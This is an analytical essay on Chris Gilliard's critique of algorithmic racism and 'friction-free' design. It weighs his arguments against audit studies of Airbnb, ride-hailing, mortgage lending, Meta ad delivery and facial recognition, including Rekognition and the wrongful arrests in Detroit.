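# Chris Gilliard on algorithmic racism and "friction-free" technology

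## The argument of "Friction-Free Racism"

Chris Gilliard is an American writer on privacy and surveillance who grew up in Detroit, took a doctorate in rhetoric and composition at Purdue University and taught English at Macomb Community College in the Detroit suburbs. He told an interviewer at the University of Virginia's law school that for years he wrote about technology while teaching ten courses a year. He came to the subject partly because his college's network blocked websites, and many of his students had no internet at home and did their work on campus. In *Through to Thriving*, a 2025 interview with Anika Collier Navaroli, he recalled that the filter blocked parts of the Bible, poems by June Jordan and E. E. Cummings, and Playboy's interview with Jimmy Carter. He campaigned against the policy and began to speak and write about such practices, which he called "digital redlining".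 He says he popularised the term but did not invent it, and believes Jathan Sadowski and Astra Taylor used it in an article before he did.

Digital redlining takes its name from redlining, the refusal of mortgages to Black neighbourhoods. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew maps of large American cities and coloured each district according to how readily its residents could get loans. In Detroit, the six-foot Birwood Wall marked the line between a white and a Black neighbourhood. Gilliard and Hugh Culik, a colleague at his college, applied the idea to campus networks in *Digital Redlining, Access, and Privacy* (2016). They describe a student, Nina, who wants to write about revenge porn and searches for it in a computer lab. Because of the filter, she finds only pages about a television drama called *Revenge*. She reasonably decides that there is little to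 the topic and picks another.

Gilliard and Culik also reviewed 109 colleges' acceptable-use policies, the rules for what students may do on the network. Research universities tended to treat the network as a place with many kinds of users, while colleges that concentrate on job training treated it as a channel for material the school had chosen. Their evidence concerns the wording of policies, and mainly class; they did not measure what students failed to find. In EDUCAUSE Review's *Pedagogy and the Logic of Platforms* (2017), Gilliard defined digital redlining more broadly, as technology policies, practices, teaching and investment decisions that enforce class boundaries and discriminate against particular groups. The term has since been applied to home internet service. Community Networks, a site on local broadband, reported that the Federal Communications Commission banned broadband discrimination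 by income, race or religion in November 2023, and later that an appeals court had struck the rules down.

Unlike someone with an ordinary complaint about poor access, Nina never learns of the barrier. "You often don't know what you're not getting," Gilliard said on the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed (2016). He took that idea much further in *Friction-Free Racism*, an essay that the online magazine Real Life published on 15 October 2018. In outline, he argues that firms that analyse faces have revived an old practice of reading character from the body, that platforms assign people a race without asking them, and that designers remove contact between strangers and sell the result as convenience. In his account, discrimination continues inside ratings, advertising and software, where the people who benefit can feel innocent, and its targets lose the warning that open hostility used to give them.

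### The copier

Gilliard builds the essay around his experiences using a photocopier. For eight years he taught in a summer programme at a university in Detroit for school pupils considering engineering careers. He normally worked in the liberal arts building, but the programme met in the engineering building, where he would arrive early to use the faculty copier. Every year someone from the engineering faculty told him off for it. Some accused him of lying, some demanded proof that he was faculty, and others said they would not argue with a student. He accepts that they may not have recognised him, but he was angry that they seemed unable to believe he *could* be a colleague. Since he was doing nothing odd, he concluded that he must have looked out of place. He calls such experiences "still a Negro" moments.

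The story is incomplete evidence of prejudice, because Gilliard does not report how the engineers treated white strangers from the liberal arts building. He uses it mainly as an example of an engineer judging that a man does not belong in a room and telling him so to his face. The rest of the essay is about what changes when the engineer uses software to make that judgment.

### Reading character from the face

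Face-analysis software can identify people or classify them. Identification matches a face to a particular person, as when a phone unlocks because the face in front of it is close enough to a stored template. Classification assigns a face to a category, such as a race, gender, mood or criminal tendency. To build a classifier, developers train a program on labeled photographs, and the program labels new faces according to the patterns it has found. If software identifies the man at the copier as Chris Gilliard, his employer could confirm whether that is a mistake. There is no comparable way to check whether he has a criminal's face, because the only standard is the labels that somebody chose for the training photographs.

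Gilliard regards identification alone as the mundane use of these systems. He writes that they typically go on to sort people by race, gender or sexuality and to guess at their emotions, intentions and character. He names three companies, Faception, NTechLab and BIOPAC, that he says claim to predict such things from physical features. Frank Pasquale (2018) provides separate support in the case of Faception. His column *When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid*, on which Gilliard draws, cites the start-up's claim that it could pick out paedophiles and terrorists by their faces. Gilliard's use of "typically" is harder to defend, because he counts no systems and does not separate what each of the three firms sells.

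Gilliard's description of these firms as heirs of phrenology is an interpretation based on history. Phrenologists attributed mental abilities to the shape of the skull. In 1883 Alphonse Bertillon, a French police officer, introduced a system for measuring and cataloguing bodies so that the authorities could tell people apart. Gilliard takes both examples from the sociologist Simone Browne's book *Dark Matters*, which traces the surveillance of Black people back to slavery. According to the criminal-justice publication Inquest, Browne argues in the book that slave traders' branding irons were an early biometric technology. Others have since made the comparison with early pseudoscience. A 2024 article in the journal *Patterns*, quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Machine learning has a pseudoscience problem* (2025), describes a deep-learning-aided resurgence of physiognomy, the reading of character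 from faces.

Gilliard also takes the term digital epidermalization from Browne. It describes technology that declares a "truth" about a person's body and identity regardless of what that person says. Browne (2010) developed the term in *Digital Epidermalization* from the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon's account of how a racist society fixes inferiority to the skin. The term fits the copier incident well, even though no machine was identifying Gilliard, because his statement that he was faculty did not count.

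Browne's examples, though, are identity cards and e-passport machines, which check who someone is without judging their character. *Controlled Measures*, another essay in Real Life, goes further and argues that biometrics was never merely identification. British officials in India wanted fingerprints because they could not tell their subjects apart. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, developed the first workable system and also treated prints as a way to grade human beings. On this view, Gilliard concedes too much when he calls unlocking a phone mundane. But the history is evidence of what officials wanted from measurement, and it does not follow that a phone's lock screen ranks anybody.

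Defenders of face classification have a better reply to the phrenology comparison, which is that phrenology failed because bumps on the skull do not track character, whereas a trained program may find correlations that hold. In one much-criticised study, researchers trained software on dating-site photographs and reported that it guessed sexual orientation better than people did. The comparison therefore does not refute face classification by itself, and Gilliard needs a reason why better measurement would not justify it. He takes one from Pasquale, then a law professor at the University of Maryland.

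Pasquale starts with ordinary faults in the data. A program that learns to identify "criminal" faces from prisoners' photographs learns only from people the police caught and the courts jailed, which leaves out many criminals. Prison may also age a face or break a nose, in which case the software detects the effects of imprisonment rather than a tendency to commit crime. The research on sexual orientation may have picked up on glasses, facial hair and smiling habits in dating-site photographs, and it used only white faces.

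Better data could fix some of that. Pasquale's deeper objection is reflexivity, the effect of social science on the society it claims only to understand. Predictions about people change them, whereas predicting that a mountain contains diamonds doesn't change the mountain. If police watch men with a certain kind of face more closely, they will find more crime among those men, and the prediction will appear to come true. Even a complete database of faces would then record a society it had helped to shape. Pasquale adds that a perfectly accurate system would still violate the rule of law, because the authorities owe a suspect a plausible explanation of why they suspect him, and a correlation with the shape of his face doesn't provide one.

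Gilliard concludes more broadly that no measurement, whether by calipers or by facial recognition, can settle a person's identity apart from the history and culture that formed it. By identity he means what kind of person someone is, which explains why he calls this conclusion obvious. The point is strong for race. Under the American "one drop" rule, a single Black ancestor made a person Black, and no camera can find that in a face, because the rule was a social one. But a program can do harm without determining anyone's true race. It only has to predict how other people would classify that person, and it can learn that from their labels. Gilliard seems to accept this. When he rejects face-scanning at the end of the essay, he says that its failure to map a person completely is only part of the reason, and he regrets that critics so often end up asking for better-regulated tools rather than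 abolition.

### Race as an advertising category

Most platforms don't need to see people's faces, but Gilliard argues that they still mark people as different by collecting data on what they do and using code to define who they are. His example is Facebook. Its interface gave users no way to state their race, but advertisers could still pay to reach them through an "ethnic affinity" that the company had assigned to them based on their behaviour.

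Gilliard places this within surveillance capitalism, the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff's term for making money from data on people's behaviour by selling it to those with an interest in what they will do next. An advertiser wants to know what a user will buy and has little reason to care how she understands her own ethnicity. The company running the platform therefore assigns race to users for profit and, Gilliard adds, for social control, instead of leaving them to describe it themselves.

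Facebook did offer the category, but it is disputable whether an affinity amounts to a race, since the word suggests a taste, which people of any race can share. Gilliard calls it a proxy. A year later he explained the mechanism to a congressional task force in *Banking on Your Data* (2019): given enough data about a person, some of it will stand in for a legally protected category, even when the system does not use the category itself. This is statistically sound, because if neighbourhood, purchases and favourite pages all vary with race, a program that sorts people on those things will sort them partly by race. The claim of "social control" needs more support than that, and Gilliard offers no separate evidence of a purpose beyond profit. His phrase "biometric determinism" is also loose here, because Facebook inferred an affinity from data about users and did not measure their bodies.

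### Other people as friction

In product design, friction is any effort or delay for the user, such as an extra click, a form or a queue. Gilliard argues that Silicon Valley also counts contact with other people as friction. His examples are Uber, the ordering screens in fast-food restaurants, and Amazon Go, a chain of grocery shops without checkouts, where customers hardly need to speak to anyone.

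Gilliard quotes the anthropologist Sally Applin on how Uber streamlined the taxi ride. The company replaced dispatchers with software and removed the language and cultural barriers of dealing directly with drivers, many of whom come from other countries. Gilliard takes this to mean that passengers experience the ride as seamless because the app has erased the driver's presence.

Anyone can check that these services reduce conversation, but their designers' motives are harder to establish. Gilliard thinks the designers regard dealings between people as inherently messy and blame differences of race, class and ethnicity. Applin's remark about cultural barriers gives this some support, but it is an outsider's description, and Gilliard quotes no designer. Designers could also want to replace cashiers with screens because cashiers cost money and queues are slow regardless of who is serving. Gilliard's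 argument can hold without the motive he proposes, though, because even if people stop dealing with one another for reasons of cost, any prejudice they had must still be expressed somewhere else.

Gilliard's first example is ratings. According to a study of Uber that he quotes, passengers who expect a seamless ride may lower a driver's score for any awkwardness. The same study cites a finding that Airbnb hosts were less likely to accept guests with African-American names. His other example is maps. Ghettotracker claimed to show users which neighbourhoods to avoid, and Gilliard says that it and similar apps, SafeRoute and Road Buddy, put a cute interface on racist ideas about danger.

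A passenger who dislikes a driver's accent gives three stars instead of five, and the company adds the score to an average. The driver may later lose work because of a low average, even though nobody has mentioned race and the passenger may not have consciously thought about it. Racism can move into code this way, in Gilliard's words, "so certain users can feel innocent and not complicit in it".

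Researchers can test whether ratings and targeting treat people unequally. Gilliard's claim about the feeling of innocence is psychological, and he cites no survey or experiment to support it, though it is a plausible reading of how the products work. His emphasis on code also fits some of his examples better than others. An Airbnb host turns down a guest by hand, with the guest's name on the screen. Targeted advertising is a much better fit, because an advertiser selects a category once and software excludes people from then on.

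The broadest concept Gilliard uses is the "racial project", which comes from the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant. A racial project is an interpretation of race that is also an effort to redistribute resources along racial lines. In his reading, an advertising category qualifies because it labels people and affects which offers they receive. No experiment could show that "racial project" is the right name for a platform, but the effects on resources can be measured, and Gilliard's case for harm depends on them.

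### The same scene with glasses

Near the end, Gilliard imagines a society in which businesses, police and ordinary citizens all scan faces. People wear some version of Google Glass or Snapchat Spectacles, two early kinds of camera eyewear, and see at a glance who does or does not belong in a place. He wonders what "Permit Patty" would do with a pair. The internet gave that nickname to a white woman who, in 2018, threatened to call the police on a Black girl selling water in San Francisco. He also asks whether he would finally be able to make his copies without a confrontation.

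His answer is no, though the glasses seem at first to solve the problem. When an engineer sees a stranger at the copier, the glasses match the stranger's face to the staff directory and display a name and department, and the engineer says good morning. The glasses establish in a second that the stranger works there, which Gilliard could not do in eight summers of telling people himself.

The problem begins when the glasses also classify people. In the world Gilliard describes, the display would add to the man's name a guess about whether he belongs or is dangerous, the kind of guess Faception claimed to make. The engineer might then call security, or just keep an eye on him, without needing to accuse anyone of lying. If the guess turned out to be wrong, the engineer could blame the glasses. Gilliard does not describe the scene in this much detail, but it follows from his premises.

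Gilliard, meanwhile, would notice nothing, which he considers a loss. He does not embrace the "still a Negro" moments, but he learns from them how the people in a room see him and how safe he is among them. He described a similar signal to Navaroli. When he walked in his own neighbourhood as a child, he would hear drivers from elsewhere lock their car doors as he passed, often with the windows down. The click was insulting but informative. Carmakers later made doors lock automatically when the driver shifts into gear, so a pedestrian could learn much less from the sound.

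Automatic car locks fit Gilliard's argument slightly awkwardly. They lock against everyone, so automation removed both the driver's hostile gesture and the warning. Face-scanning glasses would remove only the warning, if Gilliard is right that they would still sort people by race.

Almost by definition, people cannot react to a judgement they never see. Gilliard compares a landlord's open refusal with a housing advertisement that Facebook shows only to white users, so that a Black house-hunter would never know it existed. Whether hidden discrimination is worse than open discrimination is a question of values, and some people would surely prefer the hidden kind. Gilliard's own preference depends on his prediction that people wearing the glasses would remain hostile. He writes that personal surveillance technology will leave people no less racist and "more comfortable and protected in their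 racism".

In 2018, Gilliard was arguing from an imagined scene. Camera glasses are now an ordinary consumer product, and in November 2025 he told Navaroli that they bothered him more than any other device. But his prediction is about what happens to prejudice when people deal with one another through an interface, so it does not depend on glasses that classify strangers. Millions of passengers, drivers, hosts and guests were already dealing with one another that way when he wrote.

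## Whether platforms hide discrimination or reduce it

Gilliard claims that platforms make discrimination easier to commit and harder to see. Defenders of software dispute both claims. They argue that if people discriminate when they meet a stranger or read a name, a program that handles the transaction can remove the opportunity to do so, and that it leaves records people can test for discrimination.

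"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the law professor Cass Sunstein, makes the best-known argument that an algorithm's records can help expose discrimination. When a manager turns down a job applicant, nobody can run the decision again with a different name on the form, and the manager may lie about the reason or not know it. With an algorithm, an investigator can find out what its builders told it to predict and which data they used, then feed it the same application with one detail changed. Bowen, Price and colleagues tested language models this way, using mortgage applications identical except for race. Kleinberg and his co-authors make their argument conditional on laws that require companies to keep the data and give investigators access.

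Gilliard is mostly concerned with what the target of discrimination can see, and Kleinberg's group with what an investigator can. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a system could hide its decisions from the people it sorts and still be open to an audit. They do conflict over how much discrimination remains once software makes the decisions.

### Hosts who can read a name

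*Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) reported an audit study, an experiment that sends requests differing only in a signal of race. The researchers wrote to the hosts of about 6,400 Airbnb listings in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When the ‘sharing economy’ doesn’t* (2015). Hosts accepted about 42% of requests from guests with distinctively African American names and 50% from guests with distinctively white ones. Gilliard quotes this eight-point gap in relative terms, as "16 percent less likely". The gap was widest among hosts who had never had a Black guest, which led the researchers to suggest that only some hosts discriminate.

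Gilliard uses the result to argue against friction-free technology, but it supports the case for it at least as well. A hotel's website usually confirms a booking before anyone at the hotel has read the guest's name, whereas Airbnb showed the name to a host and let the host choose. The discrimination came from the hosts, and no code had to classify anyone. Gilliard's argument about concealment is stronger, because a guest who is refused can't tell prejudice from a change of plans, and it took thousands of requests to establish the pattern.

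Airbnb has since removed some opportunities for hosts to discriminate. Since 2018 hosts have seen a guest's photograph only after accepting the booking, a change that Airbnb said slightly narrowed the racial gap in booking success. The company now estimates the gap itself by assigning guests a "perceived" race. Fortune (2022) reported that for 2021 Airbnb used a sample of 750,000 requests and judged race from first names and profile photographs. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the latest published figures. Guests perceived to be Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book in 2021 and 94.8% in 2023, compared with 94.1% and 96.2% for guests perceived to be white. The gap therefore fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

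The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed booking attempts. Black guests' attempts failed about 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 and about 37% more often in 2023. The 1.4 points can't be compared with the eight points in the audit, because Airbnb's figures compare real guests, who differ in their reviews and in the places they try to book. Airbnb partly credits wider access to Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without the host's approval. That would support the case for removing human judgement, but the company also made pending requests more prominent so that fewer went unanswered, and it doesn't say how much each change contributed.

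### Refusals at the kerb and on the phone

In *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016) asked almost exactly Gilliard's question, whether ride-hailing apps were ending taxi drivers' public refusals to stop or replacing them with a private swipe on a screen. In Boston, their research assistants each ordered rides under two names, one white-sounding and one African American-sounding. Uber drivers, who saw the name only after accepting a ride, cancelled more than twice as often on the African American-sounding names.

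The passenger's name made no difference to cancellations at Lyft, but this is weak evidence that Lyft's drivers were fairer. They saw the passenger's name and photograph before accepting, so a driver who didn't want a Black passenger could ignore the request. An investigator who looked only at cancellations would have caught the Uber drivers but missed any Lyft drivers who did this. To catch them, the investigator would also need company records of the requests that drivers ignored.

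The harm to passengers varied. In Seattle, where the assistants used their own names and faces, Black riders waited 29 to 35% longer for UberX, Uber's standard service. The version that Ge and colleagues published in 2020 covers only Boston, where they found no measurable increase in waiting despite the cancellations. In a city with many drivers, a passenger whose driver cancels can soon get another driver.

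The Seattle assistants also hailed taxis from the street. The first empty taxi stopped nearly 60% of the time for the white assistants and less than 20% of the time for the Black ones. That gap was far larger than any Ge and colleagues found in the apps, and they were careful not to call ride-hailing worse than taxis.

Anne Brown compared ride-hailing apps with taxis more directly in a Los Angeles audit, described in Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer*. From October to December 2017, 18 students of similar age, dress and passenger rating ordered more than 1,700 rides through the Uber and Lyft apps and by phoning taxi dispatchers. Black riders waited longer than white riders on every service, by 52 seconds for Uber, 64 seconds for Lyft and ten and a half minutes for taxis. Taxis failed to pick up more than a quarter of Black riders, compared with about 15% of white riders. On the apps, the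 gap in cancellation rates between Black and white riders was four percentage points, and nearly everyone whose driver cancelled still got a ride.

These results are good evidence against the idea that removing contact leaves discrimination unchanged. But they are old, and the companies have had years to change what drivers see. They also don't isolate the effect of the app, because Uber and Lyft had more cars nearby and rated their drivers. Some drivers still avoided Black passengers. The app mainly made a refusal matter less to the passenger, because software immediately passed the request to another driver.

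Gilliard would notice that discrimination is harder for passengers to see on Uber than with taxis. A man who waits an extra minute for an Uber is treated much better than a man whom six taxis pass, but only the second man knows what has happened to him. Neither audit tests Gilliard's own complaint about Uber, which concerned passengers' ratings of drivers.

### Lenders without loan officers

Mortgage data can be used to test whether discrimination persists when customers deal mainly with software. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied loans on which government-backed companies or a federal insurer carry most of the risk of default, so lenders have little reason to charge borrowers of equivalent risk different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest rates, which cost them more than $450 million a year in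 total. The gap at online "fintech" lenders was about the same as at other lenders for loans backed by the government-backed companies, and smaller for some of the federally insured loans.

In a working paper, Bartlett and colleagues had found that fintech lenders did not discriminate in deciding who got a loan, while discrimination across the market had deprived minority applicants of at least 740,000 approvals between 2009 and 2015. So the software seems to have helped people get loans more than it helped them get a fair price. One plausible reason is that a program can identify customers who are unlikely to shop around, and charge them more, without data on anyone's race. But a gap in rates can be misleading, because some borrowers pay a larger fee up front in return for a lower rate, and groups may differ in how often they do so.

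More recent work also makes human loan officers look less prejudiced. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) compared lenders' decisions with recommendations from automated systems that were not told the applicant's race. Differences in financial risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving one or two percentage points. Risk factors missing from their data accounted for at least part of that remainder. If lenders already treat similar applicants alike, automation can do less to reduce discrimination.

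The race-blind systems still approved fewer minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and larger debts relative to the property's value. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on the definition. Bhutta and his co-authors looked for applicants treated differently because of their race. Gilliard's concept of digital redlining is broader. A credit score can shut a group out with no prejudiced person involved, and removing the loan officer would not prevent that.

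### The advertisement that never appears

Advertising comes closest to what Gilliard meant by racism in code. His example of the whites-only housing ad suggests an advertiser who wants to exclude people by race. In 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook then restricted that kind of targeting. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) found in *Discrimination through optimization* that an ad's audience could split along racial lines even when the advertiser excluded nobody.

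Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, but Facebook chooses who actually sees it. It runs an automatic auction for each ad space, and an ad can beat a higher bid if the system predicts that it is more relevant to the user. The researchers ran ads for homes in North Carolina at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience, varying only the property. Black users made up 51% of the audience for some ads and over 72% for others. The audience had the largest share of white users for ads for cheap houses to buy and the smallest for ads for luxury rentals, a pattern that a landlord prejudiced against Black tenants would be unlikely to choose.

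In his Real Life essay, Gilliard mentioned the complaint that Netflix recommended "Black" films mainly to certain viewers, and asked what would happen when the stakes were higher. Ali's team tested both low-stakes and high-stakes ads. An ad for hip-hop albums went to an audience that was 13% white and one for country albums to an audience that was 80% white, which might just reflect taste. But the audiences for job ads also differed by race. In the most extreme cases, an ad for lumber work reached an audience that was 72% white, and one for jobs at taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black.

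Gilliard expected feedback loops to entrench such patterns, as a system learns from the results of its own earlier choices. Ali and colleagues found that the sorting could begin before anyone had responded to an ad. They made pictures of stereotypically male or female subjects 98% transparent, so that users saw a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently to men and women, which means that its software had analyzed the hidden picture and predicted who would be interested. This test concerned sex, not race, and the researchers stress that their findings apply only to their own ads. They also decline to call every skewed audience discrimination.

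A Black house-hunter could once read the listings in a newspaper aimed at other people. On Facebook she can't browse as somebody else, and she can't correct the company's guess that she isn't interested if she doesn't know about it. An auditor can place two ads at once and compare their audiences, which an individual user can't see. Advertisers may not know who sees their ads either. Some told ProPublica they were surprised to learn that they couldn't reach a diverse audience even when they tried. Gilliard wrote that code allows people to feel innocent, but these advertisers may have been innocent.

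Kleinberg's group can cite the study as evidence that algorithms can be tested for discrimination, but the test was difficult. Facebook didn't report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers had to work it out from public voter records, and they spent over $8,500 on ads.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the delivery of housing ads, and the two sides settled within a week. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also gave up a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which measures who has seen an ad so far and adjusts delivery to bring that audience closer to the eligible one. The Justice Department announced that by the end of 2023, the difference in estimated racial makeup between the two audiences had to be 10%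 or less for 81% of the housing ads covered. An outside firm checked the figures.

That target concerns the make-up of an audience, not its size, so Meta could meet it by showing an ad to fewer people of every race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the settlement's terms allowed Meta to comply without meaningfully improving anyone's access to housing. In their tests, the system reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

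The court's oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. In September 2026, Meta's help page still had a special category for housing ads, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such pages. The category restricts what advertisers may choose, but it does not show that Meta still corrects its own ad delivery, where Ali's team had found the problem.

### The same service with and without the person

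Most of these studies compare different companies, or one company before and after it changed several things at once. To settle whether software reduces discrimination, researchers need to compare the same service with and without human contact. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It studies the Paycheck Protection Program, under which American banks and fintech lenders made government-guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The lenders carried no credit risk but had far more applications than they could handle, so they had to choose which to process first.

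Some small banks automated that work partway through. Before they did, 4.4% of their loans under the programme went to Black-owned businesses. Automation raised that share by six percentage points relative to comparable banks that hadn't automated. Part of the increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas, but 4.3 points remained after the researchers allowed for the firms' characteristics. The effect was larger in places with more anti-Black prejudice, as measured by things like racist internet searches, as one would expect if the software was replacing biased people.

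A second test used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent more or less at random to banks or fintech lenders. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get the loan at conventional lenders, but there was no gap at fintech lenders. The study has weaknesses, since Howell and colleagues mostly inferred owners' race from names and locations, and one of them worked for a company that processes documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. It is still the best evidence against Gilliard's view that taking people out of a transaction only moves their prejudice into the code.

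This evidence covers only a narrow kind of software, however. The banks automated paperwork such as checking a payroll, but they didn't use programs to predict which borrowers would repay or how much they would be willing to pay. A fairer test of Gilliard's argument would randomly assign some listings on a service like Airbnb to automatic booking and let hosts approve guests for the rest. Researchers would send both groups the same requests under different names, then follow real guests through cancellations, reviews and later bookings. If the racial gap closed at the booking stage but reopened in the reviews, Gilliard would be right that the prejudice had moved to a later stage.

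## Amazon's facial recognition and Ring doorbells

Amazon's facial recognition and Ring doorbell cameras do things that nobody did before on the same scale, such as searching thousands of mugshots for one face or filming everyone who walks past a house. Researchers can ask whether a program that checks a payroll is fairer than the clerk it replaces, but the dispute over Amazon's tools is about whether to correct and regulate them or get rid of them. Amazon and many police departments argue that the tools solve crimes, that owners share video voluntarily and that the right settings prevent errors. Gilliard told Navaroli that many surveillance technologies "should not exist", and he said in his UVA Law interview that some are "best smashed into bits".

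### Harm without misuse

Gilliard avoids the word "misuse", although people who want to regulate a technology usually worry about its misuse. Speaking to UVA Law about voice-cloning software, he said he could easily list the terrible ways people would use it, then added, "you notice I didn't say misuse".

Gilliard takes the same view of Ring. A friend in Beverly Hills bought one of the doorbells against his advice, and soon began sending him clips of passers-by who had lingered too long and asking whether to call the police. Gilliard thinks the doorbell was working exactly as it should. It made the friend anxious, so he checked it more often and felt that it was protecting him. Gilliard thinks this encourages people to buy more devices.

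Gilliard's argument about facial recognition relies on the idea of obscurity, which he takes from the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger. A stranger on a bus can see a woman's face but would have to work hard to learn her name and where she worshipped last week. That difficulty protects her, and facial recognition removes it. Gilliard describes obscurity as being able to go about one's business, see a doctor or join a protest without harassment. Making the technology more accurate would not restore obscurity, because a program that never made a mistake would end it most completely. Hartzog concludes in *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government* that regulation cannot protect people from the technology and that society must reject it entirely.

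Gilliard also compares technology companies to a restaurant that poisons its customers. Nobody would accept a new version of the dish because it "now poisons 20% fewer people". The comparison assumes part of what he needs to prove, since diners lose nothing by eating something else, whereas a camera may catch a burglar. His comparison with asbestos, which Navaroli quotes from a Washington Post profile, works better. He argued that people defend facial recognition by saying that we can't outlaw maths, though nobody objects to a ban on asbestos by saying that we can't outlaw chemistry. Many countries banned asbestos despite its usefulness because the harm was severe and builders had substitutes. A ban on facial recognition or networked doorbells would need the same kind of justification.

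His position on cameras is less absolute than "smashed into bits" suggests. He told UVA Law that people who feel they need cameras at home should go ahead, and that keeping the recordings on a server in the basement is very different from involving Amazon and a police fusion centre, where agencies pool intelligence. In *Caught in the Spotlight*, an essay on surveillance in cities, he describes waking to find his car egged. A neighbour offered to send Ring footage to the police. Gilliard declined because he lives in Dearborn, which has a large Muslim population, and he did not want to endanger a Muslim child over a mess that white vinegar would clean up. He argues that people feel compelled to act on footage once they have it, though this would also be true of footage kept on a basement server.

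### Rekognition and its settings

Gilliard has said little about Rekognition, the facial recognition service that Amazon sold to police. His essay for Real Life does not name it. VICE's *Amazon’s Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops* (early 2019) quotes him on Ring, but the reporter, not Gilliard, brings up a test of Rekognition. Civil liberties groups and computer scientists made the case against the product.

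In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members to other people's mugshots. The Intercept (2020) stressed that the false matches fell disproportionately on people of colour. Members of colour made up 20% of Congress but about 39% of the false matches, so the software wrongly matched roughly one in ten of them and one in 25 of the other members. These rates are rough because there were only 28 errors.

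Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the customer chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The ACLU had left the threshold at the default of 80%. Amazon said this was suitable for recognising hot dogs or chairs and that police should use 99%. It ran its own test at 99% against a much larger collection of faces and reported no false matches.

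This is a good answer about what the software could do, but a weaker one about how police used it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a well-known Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set a threshold. The office treated the results as leads for an investigator to check, which is a real safeguard but not the one Amazon had cited in defending its product.

In 2019 the computer scientists Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, an audit of software that labels faces as male or female. Amazon's Rekognition mislabeled about 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version and had tested classification, while police use identification. Amazon was right that an error rate for labeling someone's sex doesn't measure how often the software would match a Black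 woman to the wrong mugshot. Buolamwini answered in a commentary, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, that such services "can be abused regardless of accuracy". Twenty-five leading AI researchers also asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*.

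The audit also supports people who think companies can correct these tools, since public embarrassment had improved other companies' products within about a year. Buolamwini's earlier study, Gender Shades, had found similar errors in those products. Harvard University's *Racial Discrimination in Face Recognition Technology* recounts that IBM and Microsoft then announced changes, and that the second audit found fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

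In a December 2019 study, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, directly tested how well 189 algorithms identified people. Sojourners' *Tracked But Not Seen* repeats the widely reported finding that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, but the gap varied enormously between algorithms. When NIST used the software to search a large database for one face, some of the most accurate algorithms also had some of the smallest differences between groups. In later tests, NIST has continued to find differences in false matches between groups, although the best algorithms have become much more accurate. Amazon did not submit Rekognition to the 2019 study, so the results are better evidence of what good software can achieve than of how Amazon's performed.

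In 2018, Orlando extended a pilot of Rekognition to find out whether it could reliably identify specific people as they came into view of cameras, according to a city statement quoted by Privacy SOS. Reliable identification would have weakened the ACLU's objection about false matches but made Hartzog's worry about obscurity more urgent.

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year. Bailey (2020) reported in the magazine *Reason* that Amazon hoped Congress would set rules in the meantime, and argued that the company should abandon the technology altogether, as IBM had. Scott reports in *Amazon's Ring changes how police get doorbell footage* that Amazon extended the ban in May 2021 "until further notice". That wording sets no end date but leaves Amazon free to lift the ban at any time. Amazon continued to supply Rekognition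 to organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children, a use that would also end if Amazon abandoned the technology.

### Arrests in Detroit

Detroit police made the false arrests using software from DataWorks Plus, not Amazon's Rekognition. In January 2020 they wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches, because the software had matched a poor image from a shop's camera to his driving-licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. Gilliard, who lives nearby, told UVA Law about a Detroit man who learned that facial recognition was behind his arrest only because an officer let slip that the computer must be wrong. The police made similar mistakes with two other Black people, Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023.

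Gilliard believes there are dozens, if not hundreds, of unknown cases like these across the country. That is a guess, but suspects can't report an error if police never tell them about it. He made a similar complaint about hidden advertisements.

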